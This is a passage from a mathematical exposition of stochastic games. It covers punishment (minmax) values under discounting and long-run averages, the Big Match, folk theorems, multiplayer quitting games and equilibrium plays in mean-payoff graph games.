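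If there is only one state, the equation becomes v = λm + (1−λ)v, where m is the minmax value of the stage game. Its solution is v = m, which agrees with the earlier result for repeated games. For the punisher with two options, the equation becomes v = min{1−λ, 0.4λ + (1−λ)v}, and the solution is v = 0.4 when λ = 1/2.

The two-player version goes back to Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953), which assumed a positive probability of the game ending after every stage instead of discounting payoffs. According to the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* entry *Stochastic game*, Shapley proved that such a game has a value and that both players have stationary optimal strategies, and he gave a procedure for finding the value and these strategies. If the probability of ending is always λ, stage t takes place with probability (1−λ)ᵗ⁻¹. The expected total payoff is then the discounted payoff divided by λ,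 so both models lead to the same calculation.

### Why there is exactly one solution

The unknown values appear on both sides of the equation, so we need to prove that it has exactly one solution. Suppose f and g are two lists of guesses for the values that differ by at most d at any state, and we put each list into the right-hand side. The guesses are used only for the value at the next state, which has weight 1−λ, so each payoff in the one-shot game at a given state differs by at most (1−λ)d between the two lists.

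If no payoff in a one-shot game rises by more than c, the minmax value cannot rise by more than c either, because the punishers can keep the same mixed actions, and then no reply earns more than c extra. The two new lists therefore differ by at most (1−λ)d at any state. This makes the rule a *contraction*, meaning that it always brings lists closer together by a fixed factor, here 1−λ.

The equation has at most one solution, because the right-hand side leaves every solution unchanged, but as a contraction it would bring two different solutions closer together. To find the solution, we can start from any list of guesses, put it into the right-hand side to get a new list, and repeat. Each round changes the values by at most 1−λ times as much as the round before, so the lists converge to a limit, which solves the equation.

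Sorin, in *Discounted Stochastic Games*, gives the contraction argument for two players. The argument also works for several punishers because it never swaps the minimum and the maximum, and so does not need von Neumann's theorem. In the two-player case, *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (2018) calls the right-hand side the *Shapley operator*.

Each round also multiplies the error by at most 1−λ, so after n rounds the error is at most (1−λ)ⁿ times that of the first guess. If we start from zero at every state, n rounds give the minmax values of the game in which all payoffs after stage n are zero. The ignored stages have total weight (1−λ)ⁿ, so if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the error is at most (1−λ)ⁿ. Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, gives the corresponding bound for Shapley's model as (1−s)ⁿM/s, where s is the smallest probability of ending and M is the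 largest payoff in absolute value. The bound is divided by s because Shapley sums the payoffs without averaging them.

The calculation takes more rounds when players are more patient, that is, when λ is smaller. With payoffs between 0 and 1, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.001 takes 10 rounds if λ is 1/2, 688 if it is 0.01 and about 6,900 if it is 0.001. These are worst-case counts, and one can often stop earlier. If the last round changed no value by more than d, every value is within d(1−λ)/λ of the solution.

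### A game with two states

Suppose a game has two states, A and B. In A, the players play the matching game, where Player 1 gets 0 if all three choices match and 1 otherwise. Play moves to B after a match and otherwise stays in A. In B, Player 1 gets 0 and play returns to A, whatever the players choose.

Write a and b for Player 1's values at A and B. The equation at B is b = (1−λ)a, because Player 1 gets nothing now and a from the next stage onwards. At A, Player 1 gets

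- λ + (1−λ)a if the choices do not all match, and
- (1−λ)b if they do.

The first is larger, since b is below a, so Player 1 wants to avoid a match. We already know that independent punishers can force a match with probability 1/4 but no more, and that they do this by tossing fair coins. Therefore

a = ¾[λ + (1−λ)a] + ¼(1−λ)b.

Substituting (1−λ)a for b and collecting terms gives aλ(5−λ)/4 = 3λ/4, so

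a = 3/(5−λ) and b = 3(1−λ)/(5−λ).

For λ = 1/2, the values are 2/3 at A and 1/3 at B. If λ is 1, only the first stage counts and the value at A is 3/4, as in the one-shot game. As λ approaches 0, the values at both states approach 3/5.

Repeated substitution gets there without any algebra. The table starts from zero with λ = 1/2.

| Round | Value at A | Value at B | Largest error | Guaranteed bound |
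|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.516 | 0.188 | 0.151 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.592 | 0.258 | 0.076 | 0.083 |
| 10 | 0.666 | 0.333 | 0.0006 | 0.0007 |

For example, the value at A in the second round is ¾(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.375) + ¼ × 0.5 × 0 = 0.516. The punishment is correct from the first round, even though the values are still far off, because the punishers should toss fair coins in every round.

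In this game the best punishment at A happens to be the same as in a single stage. That changes if only a match on 2 sends play to B, while a match on 1 leaves it in A. Against fair coins, Player 1 would then always choose 1, never visit B and earn 3/4. With λ = 1/2, the punishers do better by each choosing 1 with a probability of about 0.54, which makes Player 1's two choices equally good and lowers the value at A to about 0.711. This probability and the value at A depend on each other, so they have to be computed together.

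The equation also works for punishers who randomise in other ways, as long as the one-stage minmax allows the same kind of randomisation. If the punishers in the original two-state game can force a match with probability q, the value at A is (1−q)/(1 + q(1−λ)), and the value at B is (1−λ) times the value at A.

| Punishers | Probability of a match | Value at A | A and B for λ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
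| May not randomise | 0 | 1 | 1 and 1/2 |
| Randomise independently | 1/4 | 3/(5−λ) | 2/3 and 1/3 |
| Share a hidden coin | 1/2 | 1/(3−λ) | 2/5 and 1/5 |

The hidden coin must be tossed anew at every visit to A. As in the one-shot game, the values for a shared coin are also Player 1's maxmin values. When λ is 1/2, Player 1 can guarantee an expected payoff of 2/5 from A by tossing a fair coin at every visit to A.

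### Why the punishers need only the current state

We still have to show that the equation's solution is the minmax value of the infinite game. The proof has two halves, and the first also gives the punishers' strategy.

Let w be the solution. At each state, let the punishers play mixed actions that achieve the minimum in the equation. Then after every history that ends in state sₜ, and whatever player i does,

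E[λrₜ + (1−λ)w(sₜ₊₁)] ≤ w(sₜ),

where E is the expectation given that history. Multiply this inequality by (1−λ)ᵗ⁻¹ and add up the inequalities for all stages. Every w except the first cancels, because each appears once on the left and once on the right with the same weight. What remains is

E[λr₁ + λ(1−λ)r₂ + λ(1−λ)²r₃ + …] ≤ w(s₁).

The left-hand side is player i's expected discounted payoff. The punishers can therefore hold player i to w(s₁) with a stationary strategy.

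For the other half, let the punishers use any strategies. After each history, player i can work out the mixed actions they will use next. By the equation, player i then has a reply that makes the expectation in the first inequality at least w(sₜ). If player i always uses such a reply, adding up the stages gives a payoff of at least w(s₁). The punishers therefore cannot hold player i below w(s₁) by making their actions depend on the history.

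*Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure* (2025) calls this result well known and cites Neyman. *The Modified Stochastic Games* adds that the discounted minmax value stays the same if all players, including the punished one, may use only stationary strategies. Once the punishers fix their stationary strategies, the punished player faces a *Markov decision process*, which is a stochastic game with one player. Fink showed in 1964 that the corresponding one-player equation is also a contraction. Renault (2019) explains in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* that the player in such a process has a best strategy that is stationary and pure. Checking how severe a proposed punishment is therefore requires comparing only finitely many replies.

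Stationary punishments work because the future of an infinite discounted game has the same length and weights at every visit to A. This is no longer true if the players know that the game will end after n stages. The punisher with two options should then give Player 1 a payoff of 0.4 at every stage except the last, and 0 at the last, when moving to a state that is better for Player 1 no longer matters. Renault shows that players in such games have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state and the stage number.

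In an equilibrium with threats, the players switch to the stationary punishment only after someone deviates. The same punishment works from whichever state the game is in after the deviation, so they do not need a separate plan for each history.

### When a breach changes the state

In a stochastic game, a player's punishment value after a breach depends on the state the breach leads to. The condition for a breach not to be profitable is still λB + (1−λ)v ≤ c, where B is the player's payoff at the stage of the breach and c is the agreement's value to the player from that stage onwards, but v is now the expected minmax value at the next state.

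For example, suppose an agreement in the two-state game requires a match at A with probability 1. If Player 1 avoids the match, Player 1 gets 1 at once and play stays in A, so the breach is worth λ + 3(1−λ)/(5−λ). If Player 1 accepts the match, the next two stages pay nothing, so the agreement is worth at most (1−λ)², even if every later visit to A pays 1. For λ = 1/2, this is 1/4, compared with 5/6 for the breach, so no equilibrium can include such a match. In general, Player 1 can accept such a match only if λ is at most 3 − 2√2, or about 0.17.

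Without state B, the limit would be 1/5. State B makes the punishment harsher, lowering Player 1's value after a breach from 0.75 to about 0.62 near the limit. But it also doubles the number of stages at which the agreed match gives Player 1 nothing. The second effect is slightly stronger, so Player 1 has to be more patient than in the repeated matching game.

### A separate calculation for each player

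The numbers 2/3 and 1/3 apply only to Player 1. Suppose that Players 2 and 3 get 1 for each match and 0 otherwise. To punish Player 2, Players 1 and 3 choose different numbers at every visit to A, so there is never a match. Player 2's value is therefore 0 at both states, and so is Player 3's. Each player needs a separate set of equations, which uses that player's payoffs and treats all the others as punishers. If the players discount differently, each set uses the punished player's λ, because the punishers' payoffs do not appear in it.

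Replacing the one-stage minmax with an equilibrium of the one-stage game gives an equation for equilibrium payoffs. Sorin uses this idea to prove that every finite discounted stochastic game has an equilibrium in stationary strategies. However, the replacement is not a contraction, and the equation may have many solutions. With λ = 1/2, for instance, the players are in equilibrium if all three toss fair coins at A, which gives Player 1 exactly 2/3. They are also in equilibrium if Player 1 always chooses 1 and the others always choose 2, which gives Player 1 a payoff of 1. The minmax equation has only one solution, so it gives a definite lower bound even where the equilibrium payoffs are not unique.

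Each round of substitution requires solving a one-stage problem for every state. Each problem is a linear program if there is one punisher or if the punishers share a hidden coin, but even one problem can be hard to solve if several punishers randomise independently.

Changing states can complicate the answer even with one punisher. In an example from Renault, Player 1 and an opponent each choose between two actions. If both choose their first action, Player 1 gets 0 and they play again. If exactly one of them does, Player 1 gets 1 forever, and if neither does, Player 1 gets 0 forever. While they are still playing, the one-stage game is:

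| | Opponent's first action | Opponent's second action |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1's first action** | (1−λ)v | 1 |
| **Player 1's second action** | 1 | 0 |

The value of this table is 1/(2 − (1−λ)v). Setting it equal to v gives v = 1/(1+√λ). For λ = 1/2, the rounds of substitution converge to an irrational number, about 0.586, even though each round is a linear program with a rational answer.

In practice, one may only be able to solve the one-stage problems approximately. If the punishers' mixed actions are within ε of the best at every state, then by Sorin's argument the whole punishment is within ε/λ of the best, because an error of ε can recur at every stage. Solving each round only to within ε also leaves an error of up to ε/λ in the computed values, however many rounds one runs. For an overall error of 0.01, an ε of 0.005 is enough if λ is 1/2, but ε must be 0.0001 if λ is 0.01. Computing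 the values for patient players therefore takes both more rounds and a more accurate solution in each.

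## Long-run average payoffs: the limit of patient players

In a discounted game, the best punishment usually depends on λ, but the punishers may not know the punished player's λ. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (Neyman, 2026) gives the example of countries that cut emissions at a cost today to reduce the risk of a worse climate later. How much each country will pay depends on its discount rate, which other countries know only roughly and its own agencies may dispute. If the players are patient, the punishers want one punishment that works for every small λ and over every long horizon.

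### One punishment for every long horizon

A number v is player i's *uniform minmax value* at a state if, for every ε above zero, there is a horizon N such that

- the punishers have strategies that hold player i's expected average payoff over the first n stages to at most v + ε, for every n ≥ N and whatever player i does, and
- against any strategies of the punishers, player i has a reply that earns an expected average of at least v − ε over the first n stages, for every n ≥ N.

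If such a value exists, the discounted minmax values converge to it as λ goes to zero, so it must equal their limit. But the existence of the limit does not prove that such a value exists, because each λ has its own best punishment, whereas here the punishers must choose one punishment before λ or n is fixed.

In the game with states A and B, where a three-way match at A sends play to B for one stage, Player 1's discounted values at both states tend to 3/5 as λ goes to zero. We can check this by counting stages. Against fair coins, each stage in A produces a match with probability 1/4, so play spends an average of four stages in A, ending with the match, and then one stage in B. Player 1 gets 1 at three of these five stages.

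Fair coins are the best punishment for every λ in this game, so the punishers do not need to know λ. Starting from A, fair coins hold Player 1's average over n stages to at most 3/5 + 0.15/n, which is within 0.01 of the limit from the fifteenth stage on. Player 1 can guarantee an average of at least 3/5 from A over every horizon by choosing, at each visit to A, whichever option has at most a 1/4 chance of a match. Starting from B instead lowers Player 1's total by at most 0.6 points, which does not affect the long-run average.

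If the punishers share a hidden coin, a match happens on average at half of the visits to A. Player 1 then averages one point every three stages, so the limit is 1/3.

### Why the discounted values converge

The discounted minmax values of a finite game have a limit as λ goes to zero. They cannot keep oscillating as sin(1/λ) does, because they are defined by polynomial equations and inequalities. The punishers' probabilities are nonnegative and add up to 1, independent randomisation multiplies them, and the equation for the values involves only addition, multiplication and comparison.

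A set is *semialgebraic* if it is a finite union of sets, each described by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. By the Tarski–Seidenberg theorem, such a set remains semialgebraic if we drop some of its coordinates. We can therefore drop the strategies and keep only λ and the value at each state. A bounded semialgebraic function of λ has a limit as λ goes to zero.

Renault presents this argument for two players, following Bewley and Kohlberg (1976). When λ is near zero, the value is a power series in λ^(1/M) for some whole number M. For example, a game discussed earlier has value 1/(1+√λ) = 1 − √λ + λ − …, which tends to 1 as λ tends to 0. The series also limits how much the value can change between two nearby small values of λ, a bound the punishers will need.

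### The Big Match

In the Big Match, Player 1 tries to predict Player 2's picks, and the game goes on until Player 1 first predicts 1. This time, let Player 2 get 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so that Player 1 is the punisher. Player 2's payoffs are:

| | Player 2 picks 0 | Player 2 picks 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 predicts 0** | 0, and the game goes on | 1, and the game goes on |
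| **Player 1 predicts 1** | 1 forever | 0 forever |

Player 2 can guarantee 1/2 by tossing a fair coin at every stage. In the discounted game, Player 1 can hold Player 2 to 1/2 by predicting 1 with probability λ/(1+λ) at every stage, which makes both picks worth 1/2. The discounted value is therefore 1/2 for every λ.

This punishment works only for the λ it was designed for. With λ = 0.01, Player 1 predicts 1 about once in 101 stages. Always picking 0 then gives Player 2 nothing for 100 stages on average and 1 at every stage after that. Player 2's average payoff over 10,000 stages is about 0.99.

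No other stationary punishment does better in the long run. If Player 1 never predicts 1, Player 2 can always pick 1 and get 1 each time. If Player 1 predicts 1 with any fixed positive probability, Player 2 can keep picking 0 until Player 1 wrongly predicts 1.

Player 1 gains nothing by varying the probability from stage to stage. If Player 1 is certain to predict 1 eventually, Player 2 again picks 0 until that happens. Otherwise, the chance that Player 1 first predicts 1 after stage T becomes negligible as T grows, so Player 2 chooses a large T and picks 0 up to stage T and 1 afterwards. If Player 1 predicts 1 by stage T, Player 2 gets 1 forever. If not, Player 2 almost certainly gets 1 at every stage after T. Player 2's long-run average is close to 1 in both cases.

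David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson showed in 1968 that Player 1 can succeed by using the history. In Renault's version of the strategy, Player 1 chooses a large whole number M and keeps a score m, which is the number of times Player 2 has picked 0 minus the number of times Player 2 has picked 1. At each stage, Player 1 predicts 1 with probability

1/(m + M + 1)².

Each time Player 2 picks 1 and the game goes on, Player 2 gains a point but m falls, so Player 1 becomes more likely to predict 1 and leave Player 2 with 0 forever. Each time Player 2 picks 0 and the game goes on, Player 2 gets nothing and m rises, so Player 1 becomes less likely to make the wrong prediction that Player 2 is waiting for.

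The proof bounds Player 2's payoffs before and after the game stops. When m reaches −M, Player 1 predicts 1 with certainty. While the game continues, Player 2 can therefore have picked 1 at most M more times than 0, so Player 2's total payoff is at most half a point per stage plus M/2 points.

For the rest of the proof, count each stage before the game stops as worth exactly 1/2 to Player 2, and each stage from then on as worth 0 or 1, depending on how it stopped. We want to show that the expected worth of any stage is at most

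c(M) = 1/2 + 1/(2(M+1)).

This is clear if M is 0, because c(0) = 1. For larger M, suppose the bound holds when there is one stage fewer to go. If Player 2 picks 1, the game stops at 0 with probability 1/(M+1)², and otherwise continues as if M were smaller by one. If Player 2 picks 0, the game stops at 1 with the same probability, and otherwise continues as if M were larger by one. The expected worth is therefore at most

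(1 − 1/(M+1)²) c(M−1) or 1/(M+1)² + (1 − 1/(M+1)²) c(M+1).

Both expressions equal c(M), so the bound also holds with the extra stage. Putting the two parts together, Player 2's average over n stages is at most

1/2 + 1/(2(M+1)) + M/(2n).

With M = 99, this is at most 0.51 for every horizon of 9,900 stages or more. The uniform minmax value is therefore 1/2, but Player 1 must use the history of play to enforce it.

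### Adjusting the weight to past payoffs

Neyman's 2003 existence proof extends this idea to finite stochastic games with any number of players. It uses the method that Jean-François Mertens and Neyman used to prove the two-player case in 1981.

The punishers must keep the expected minmax value at the next state from exceeding the value at the current one, up to a small error. Otherwise player i could wait for a better state and then defend its value. But this condition is not enough. In the Big Match, the value is 1/2 while the game goes on, and 0 or 1 once it has stopped. If the punisher predicts 1 with any positive probability, the expected value rises when player 2 picks 0, so a punisher who allowed no rise would always predict 0. Player 2 would then pick 1 and get 1 at every stage, although the value of the current state would still be 1/2.

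The punishers therefore also keep track of what player i has actually earned. They use the discounted punishments, but choose a new λ at each stage:

1. They keep an account d, which starts at some large number. After each stage they add the value at the next state, subtract player i's payoff and add a small allowance. If the result is below the starting level, they reset d to that level.
2. They set λ by a decreasing function of d, such as 1/(d ln² d).
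3. At the next stage, they play the best punishment for this λ at the current state.

If player i has earned too much, d falls and λ rises, so the punishers concentrate on current payoffs, whereas they can give more weight to future ones if player i has earned little. The strategy for the Big Match follows the same pattern. While the game goes on, m is twice the total shortfall of Player 2's payoffs from 1/2. Except when Player 1 predicts 1 for certain, predicting 1 with probability 1/(m+M+1)² is the best punishment for λ = 1/((m+M+1)² − 1).

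To see why the method works, write vλ(s) for player i's discounted minmax value. By the discounted equation, the punishers can ensure that

E[vλ(sₜ₊₁)] − vλ(sₜ) ≤ λ E[vλ(sₜ₊₁) − rₜ]

after every history. The value of the state can rise only if player i's current payoff is low, and then by at most λ times the shortfall. Changing λ between stages also changes the values, but by the power series this effect is small if λ changes slowly.

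Renault presents the argument for the player who wants a high payoff, with an allowance of 4ε. When we reverse the signs for the punishers, the value of the current state, plus a small correction that depends on λ, falls by at least 2ελ in expectation at each stage. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, it follows that the expected value of the state never rises much above its starting level, and that the expected sum of all the λs the punishers use is at most 1/ε.

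The account is at its lowest level only when λ is at its highest. The expected sum of the λs is bounded, so the expected number of such stages is bounded too, however long the game lasts. At all other stages the account records the shortfall without any reset. Player i's total payoff is therefore at most the sum of the state values, plus the allowances and a bounded amount for the resets. Over a long horizon, the player's average payoff is at most slightly above the limit of the discounted values.

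Player i defends the same number in the same way. After each history, player i computes the punishers' next mixed actions, chooses a reply that satisfies the reverse inequality, and adjusts λ in the opposite direction. As in the discounted case, the argument also holds when several punishers randomise independently.

Punishers do not always need such a record. *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure* proves that a stationary punishment is enough when only one state lets the game continue and players get nothing until the game ends and a positive payoff when it does. The proof takes the best discounted punishments and lets λ go to zero. If player i's reply to the limiting punishment never ends the game, player i gets 0, which is no more than the minmax value. This argument fails in the Big Match because Player 2 receives payoffs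 while the game continues, and so can average 1 against the limiting punishment, which is to predict 0 forever.

### When the notions of long-run value come apart

Neyman's 2003 paper also gives a one-player example that shows what can go wrong with infinitely many states. The player starts at 0, chooses to go up or down the integers, and then moves one step at a time in that direction forever. On the way up, the player gets 1 at step 1, steps 6 to 23, steps 120 to 719 and so on, and 0 at the steps in between. On the way down, the 1s and 0s are swapped. Each block of equal payoffs ends just before a factorial (2, 6, 24, 120, 720 and so on), so each new block is far longer than everything before it.

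After 719 steps, the player's average payoff is 0.86 going up and 0.14 going down. After 5,039 steps, it is 0.12 going up and 0.88 going down. A player who knows the horizon can pick the better direction, but the best average keeps moving between about 1/2 and about 1 as the horizon grows, so it has no limit and the game has no uniform value. Both directions are worth 1 if the payoff is the highest level to which the average keeps returning, and 0 if it is the lowest.

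Now let a fair coin choose the direction and let the player get 1/2 at the first stage. The expected payoff is 1/2 at every stage, so the uniform value is 1/2. But the limit superior of the average payoff is still 1 and the limit inferior is still 0, whichever way the coin falls.

This problem does not arise in finite games. Neyman proved that the punishers can keep even the limit superior of player i's average to at most v + ε in expectation, and that player i can defend v − ε even for the limit inferior. The minmax value is therefore the same whichever of the two limits a paper uses.

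### Folk theorems for stochastic games

By the same reasoning as for other payoffs, a strategy profile that is an ε-equilibrium over every long horizon gives each player a payoff of at least the uniform minmax value, up to a small error.

In the game with states A and B, suppose again that Players 2 and 3 get 1 for each match and 0 otherwise. If a share q of all stages are matches, then another share q are visits to B, so Player 1 averages 1 − 2q. Player 1's bound is 3/5, so q can be at most 1/5. The players can reach this limit by agreeing to match at every fourth visit to A. If Player 1 breaks the agreement, the others toss fair coins forever, which holds Player 1 to 3/5.

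Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues (2009), in *Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games*, prove a folk theorem for games in which the players see the state but may not see each other's actions. They see a public signal instead, and their equilibria must remain equilibria after every public history. As λ goes to zero, the set of equilibrium payoffs converges to the set of all feasible payoff vectors that give each player at least the limit of the discounted minmax values, if the following conditions hold:

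- The long-run feasible payoffs and minmax values do not depend on the starting state.
- The set of feasible and individually rational payoffs has the same dimension as the number of players.
- Each action of a player changes the probabilities of the next state and signal in a way that no mixture of the player's other actions can imitate, when the others play any given pure actions.
- For each pair of players and each state, there are mixed actions at which the public can statistically distinguish deviations by one of the two from deviations by the other.

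The game with states A and B does not satisfy the dimension condition, because Players 2 and 3 always get the same payoff. The agreement above is a Nash equilibrium, but the theorem does not cover it.

The starting state does not matter if the game is *irreducible*, which means that play can get from any state to any other under every pure stationary strategy profile. Play then eventually reaches every state, and the stages before that do not affect the long-run average. This condition is stronger than necessary. In the game with states A and B, play may never leave A, but it always returns from B after one stage, so both states have the same long-run values. In the Big Match, the starting state matters because play cannot leave the two states where the game has stopped.

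Prajit Dutta proved the first of these theorems in 1995 for players who see all past actions. Hörner and colleagues note that his assumptions otherwise match theirs. Drew Fudenberg and Yuichi Yamamoto independently proved a version for irreducible games with public signals. They required the signals alone to reveal who had deviated, whereas Hörner and colleagues also let players learn from changes in the state.

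For example, suppose two players observe only the state, not each other's actions. Player 1 acts in state 1 and Player 2 acts in state 2. The player whose turn it is can choose L, which gives both players 1, or R, which gives the chooser 0 and the other player 3. If both always choose R and spend equal time in the two states, they average 1.5 each. But each can secure at least 1 by always choosing L.

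If L passes the turn to the other player with probability 0.9 and R with probability 0.1, the players can judge from the length of a turn whether its owner has been choosing R, and the folk theorem holds. Patient players can then get as close as they like to 1.5 each, or to 55/28 (about 1.96) for one and 1 for the other. If L and R pass the turn with the same probability, nobody can detect a deviation, and the only equilibrium payoff is 1 each.

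### Three or more players

Every finite discounted game has a stationary equilibrium for each λ, but a different λ may require a different equilibrium. A *uniform ε-equilibrium* is a single strategy profile that is an ε-equilibrium for every sufficiently small λ and every sufficiently long horizon, with payoffs that stay close to the same vector. Nicolas Vieille proved in 2000 that every finite two-player stochastic game has one for every ε > 0. In *Uniform Equilibrium*, Solan asked whether this is true for any number of players. Neyman still called it "a foundational open problem in game theory" in a 2026 paper, and nobody has found a counterexample.

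The uniform minmax value gives the players a punishment in every such game, but a punishment needs time to work. If a player's breach ends the game, the others have no chance to respond. In a *quitting game*, each player chooses at every stage whether to continue or quit, and the game ends as soon as anyone quits. Solan describes a three-player example due to János Flesch, Frank Thuijsman and Koos Vrieze. Everyone gets 0 for as long as all three continue, and the final payoffs are:

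| Who quits | Payoffs of Players 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|
| Player 1 alone | 1, 3, 0 |
| Player 2 alone | 0, 1, 3 |
| Player 3 alone | 3, 0, 1 |
| Players 1 and 2 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Players 1 and 3 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Players 2 and 3 | 1, 1, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 |

This game has no stationary equilibrium, and no stationary ε-equilibrium for small ε. But the players can take turns quitting with probability 1/2, Player 1 at the first stage, Player 2 at the second and Player 3 at the third, and then repeat the cycle. Their expected payoffs are 1, 2 and 1.

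At the first stage, Player 1 gets 1 by quitting. If Player 1 continues, the expected payoffs become 1, 1 and 2, so Player 1 is indifferent. Player 2 expects 1/2 from quitting at once and 2 from continuing. Player 3 expects 1 either way. The same comparison applies at every later stage with the roles rotated, so nobody can gain by deviating.

Solan proved in 1999 that a uniform equilibrium payoff exists in every three-player game with only one state that play can leave. With four players, a cycle like the one above may not exist. Most earlier proofs constructed equilibria in which the players stay close to some stationary profile, test each other's behaviour statistically and punish anyone who fails the test. Solan and Vieille found a four-player quitting game that has no equilibrium of this kind, so a general proof would need another approach.

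Solan and Vieille's 2025 paper solves another class of games with any number of players. In these games, only one state lets play continue, nobody receives anything until the game ends, and all final payoffs are positive. Some combinations of actions are certain to keep the game going, and two of these are connected if they differ in only one player's action. The theorem requires each connected group to contain a situation in which two or more players can end the game by changing their actions together, but cannot end it if only some of them change. In the equilibria, the players threaten to punish anyone who deviates by holding that player to the minmax value.

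*Stopping games* generalise quitting games by letting payoffs change over time and with random public events. Simon, Solan and Tomkowicz (2026), in *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration*, prove that every three-player stopping game has an ε-equilibrium if the payoffs satisfy a mild condition that keeps expectations finite. With more players, their proof also needs the public events to supply fresh randomness forever, as repeated public tosses of a fair coin would. The players use this randomness to coordinate who might stop next. It is unknown whether every four-player stopping game has an ε-equilibrium without it.

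According to *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a related open question is whether an ε-equilibrium always exists in games where any number of players move simultaneously and each wants play to reach a target.

Private signals would resolve the difficulty. Solan and Vieille proved in 2002 that every finite stochastic game has a uniform equilibrium payoff if a device can send each player a private signal at every stage. The device needs to remember only its own past signals and does not have to observe the play. The players punish anyone who disobeys its recommendations. With such a device, the lower bound on a player's payoff is the long-run correlated minmax value. For Player 1 in the game with states A and B, this lowers the bound from 3/5 to 1/3.

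## Games on graphs: from state values to equilibrium plays

Randomness causes many of the difficulties with stochastic games. When transitions are deterministic and players use pure strategies, the state values determine exactly which plays are equilibria. Ummels and Wojtczak (2011), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Limit-Average Games*, use this fact in a procedure for finite graphs. The procedure computes every player's value at every state, removes the moves that would give a player an incentive to deviate, and searches the remaining graph for a path with the desired payoffs. Payoffs are long-run averages, taken as the limit inferior when the average does not converge.

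### A game with four states

*Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Mean-payoff Games* (Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard, 2023) gives a small example. A token starts at a. Player 1 owns a and can send the token to b or c. Player 2 owns b and can send it to a or d. Once the token reaches c or d, it stays there.

| What the token does in the long run | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at c | 1 | 1 |
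| Stays at d | 2 | 2 |
| Moves between a and b forever | 0 | 3 |

Player 1's value at a is 1. Moving to c secures 1, and Player 1 cannot secure more, because Player 2 can send the token from b back to a every time. Player 2's value at b is 2. Moving to d secures 2, and if Player 2 sends the token to a instead, Player 1 can move it to c, where Player 2 gets only 1.

Call a play an *equilibrium play* if some pure Nash equilibrium produces it. There are two kinds from a:

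- The token goes straight to c. Player 2 threatens to return it from b to a every time, so Player 1 cannot get more than 1.
- The token moves between a and b for some number of rounds and then goes to d. Player 1 would get less by leaving early for c. If Player 2 fails to move to d when agreed, Player 1 moves to c.

The endless cycle between a and b is not an equilibrium play, because Player 1 gets 0 and could get 1 by moving to c.

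Now suppose that the token goes to b, returns to a and then goes to c. Both players get 1, as if it had gone straight to c. This is at least each player's value at the starting state, since Player 2's value at a is only 1. But this is not an equilibrium play, because Player 2 could have moved to d when the token was at b. Checking only the starting state is therefore not enough. When players take turns, a player's payoff must be at least the value of every visited state that the player controls.

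### The coalition moves first

Ummels and Wojtczak also allow several players to move at the same time. If the punishers use pure strategies, player i knows exactly what they will do next and can choose a reply. The procedure therefore turns the game into a two-player zero-sum game in which the coalition of punishers moves first:

1. At the current state, the coalition announces an action for each punisher.
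2. Player i sees the announcement and chooses an action.
3. The game moves to the state to which these actions lead.

Player i tries to maximize the long-run average, and the coalition tries to minimize it. In the matching game, this gives Player 1 a pure minmax value of 1.

Two-player games of this kind, with turns and long-run averages, are called *mean-payoff games*. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski proved in 1979 that both sides have optimal strategies that are pure and stationary. Each side has one such strategy that is optimal from every state, so the punishers need only one list for each player they might punish, with one joint action per state.

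If the original game is turn-based, the punishers lose nothing by announcing their moves, because they never choose at the same time as player i. Player i has one strategy that guarantees the value, even against punishers who share randomness that player i cannot see, so the maxmin value and all three kinds of minmax value are equal.

*The Complexity of Infinitely Repeated Alternating Move Games* (2012) called it a long-standing open question whether mean-payoff games can be solved in polynomial time. The severity of a proposed stationary punishment is easy to check, though. Once the punishers' moves are fixed, only player i has choices left on the graph, and the best response is to go to the reachable cycle with the highest average reward and stay on it. Richard Karp's 1978 algorithm finds that cycle in polynomial time.

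### Moves that tempt nobody

Let vᵢ(s) be player i's pure minmax value at state s, and let z be a proposed payoff vector, with zᵢ for player i. A joint action at s is *secure* for z if

vᵢ(t) ≤ zᵢ

for every player i and every state t that the game could reach if player i alone chose any available action while the others kept to theirs. This includes the state that the game reaches if nobody deviates. The *secure-move graph* G(z) keeps all the states of the game but only the moves that some secure joint action produces.

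In the four-state game, the values are:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1's value** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Player 2's value** | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

We can now test the three possible payoff vectors:

| Proposed payoffs | Secure moves | Paths from a with these payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | a to c, and staying at c | Straight to c |
| (2, 2) | All | Any path that reaches d |
| (0, 3) | None | None |

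The move from a to b is not secure for (1, 1), because Player 2 would get only 1 and Player 2's value at b is 2. No move is secure for (0, 3), because Player 1's value is at least 1 at every state.

### Why the test is exact

A vector z is the payoff vector of a pure Nash equilibrium from s₀ if and only if G(z) contains an infinite path from s₀ along which each player i's average payoff is zᵢ.

Suppose first that there is such a path. The players follow it by choosing a secure joint action at each step. If player i alone deviates and the game leaves the path, the others switch forever to their stationary punishment against player i. Let t be the first state off the path. Since the joint action was secure, vᵢ(t) is at most zᵢ, and the punishment holds player i's average from t onwards to at most vᵢ(t). The moves before t have no effect on a long-run average. Player i therefore gets at most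 zᵢ, which is what following the path would have paid. (The others can ignore a deviation that does not change the next state, because rewards depend only on the states.)

Conversely, suppose that the play of a pure Nash equilibrium with payoff vector z at some point uses a joint action that is not secure. Then some player i has an action that leads to a state t with vᵢ(t) > zᵢ. As in the proof of the on-path bound, player i would gain by following the equilibrium up to that point, taking this action and then using a reply that averages more than zᵢ. This contradicts equilibrium, so every move of the play is secure, and the play is a path of the required kind.

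On these graphs, then, a play that respects the on-path bound throughout needs no further property to be an equilibrium play.

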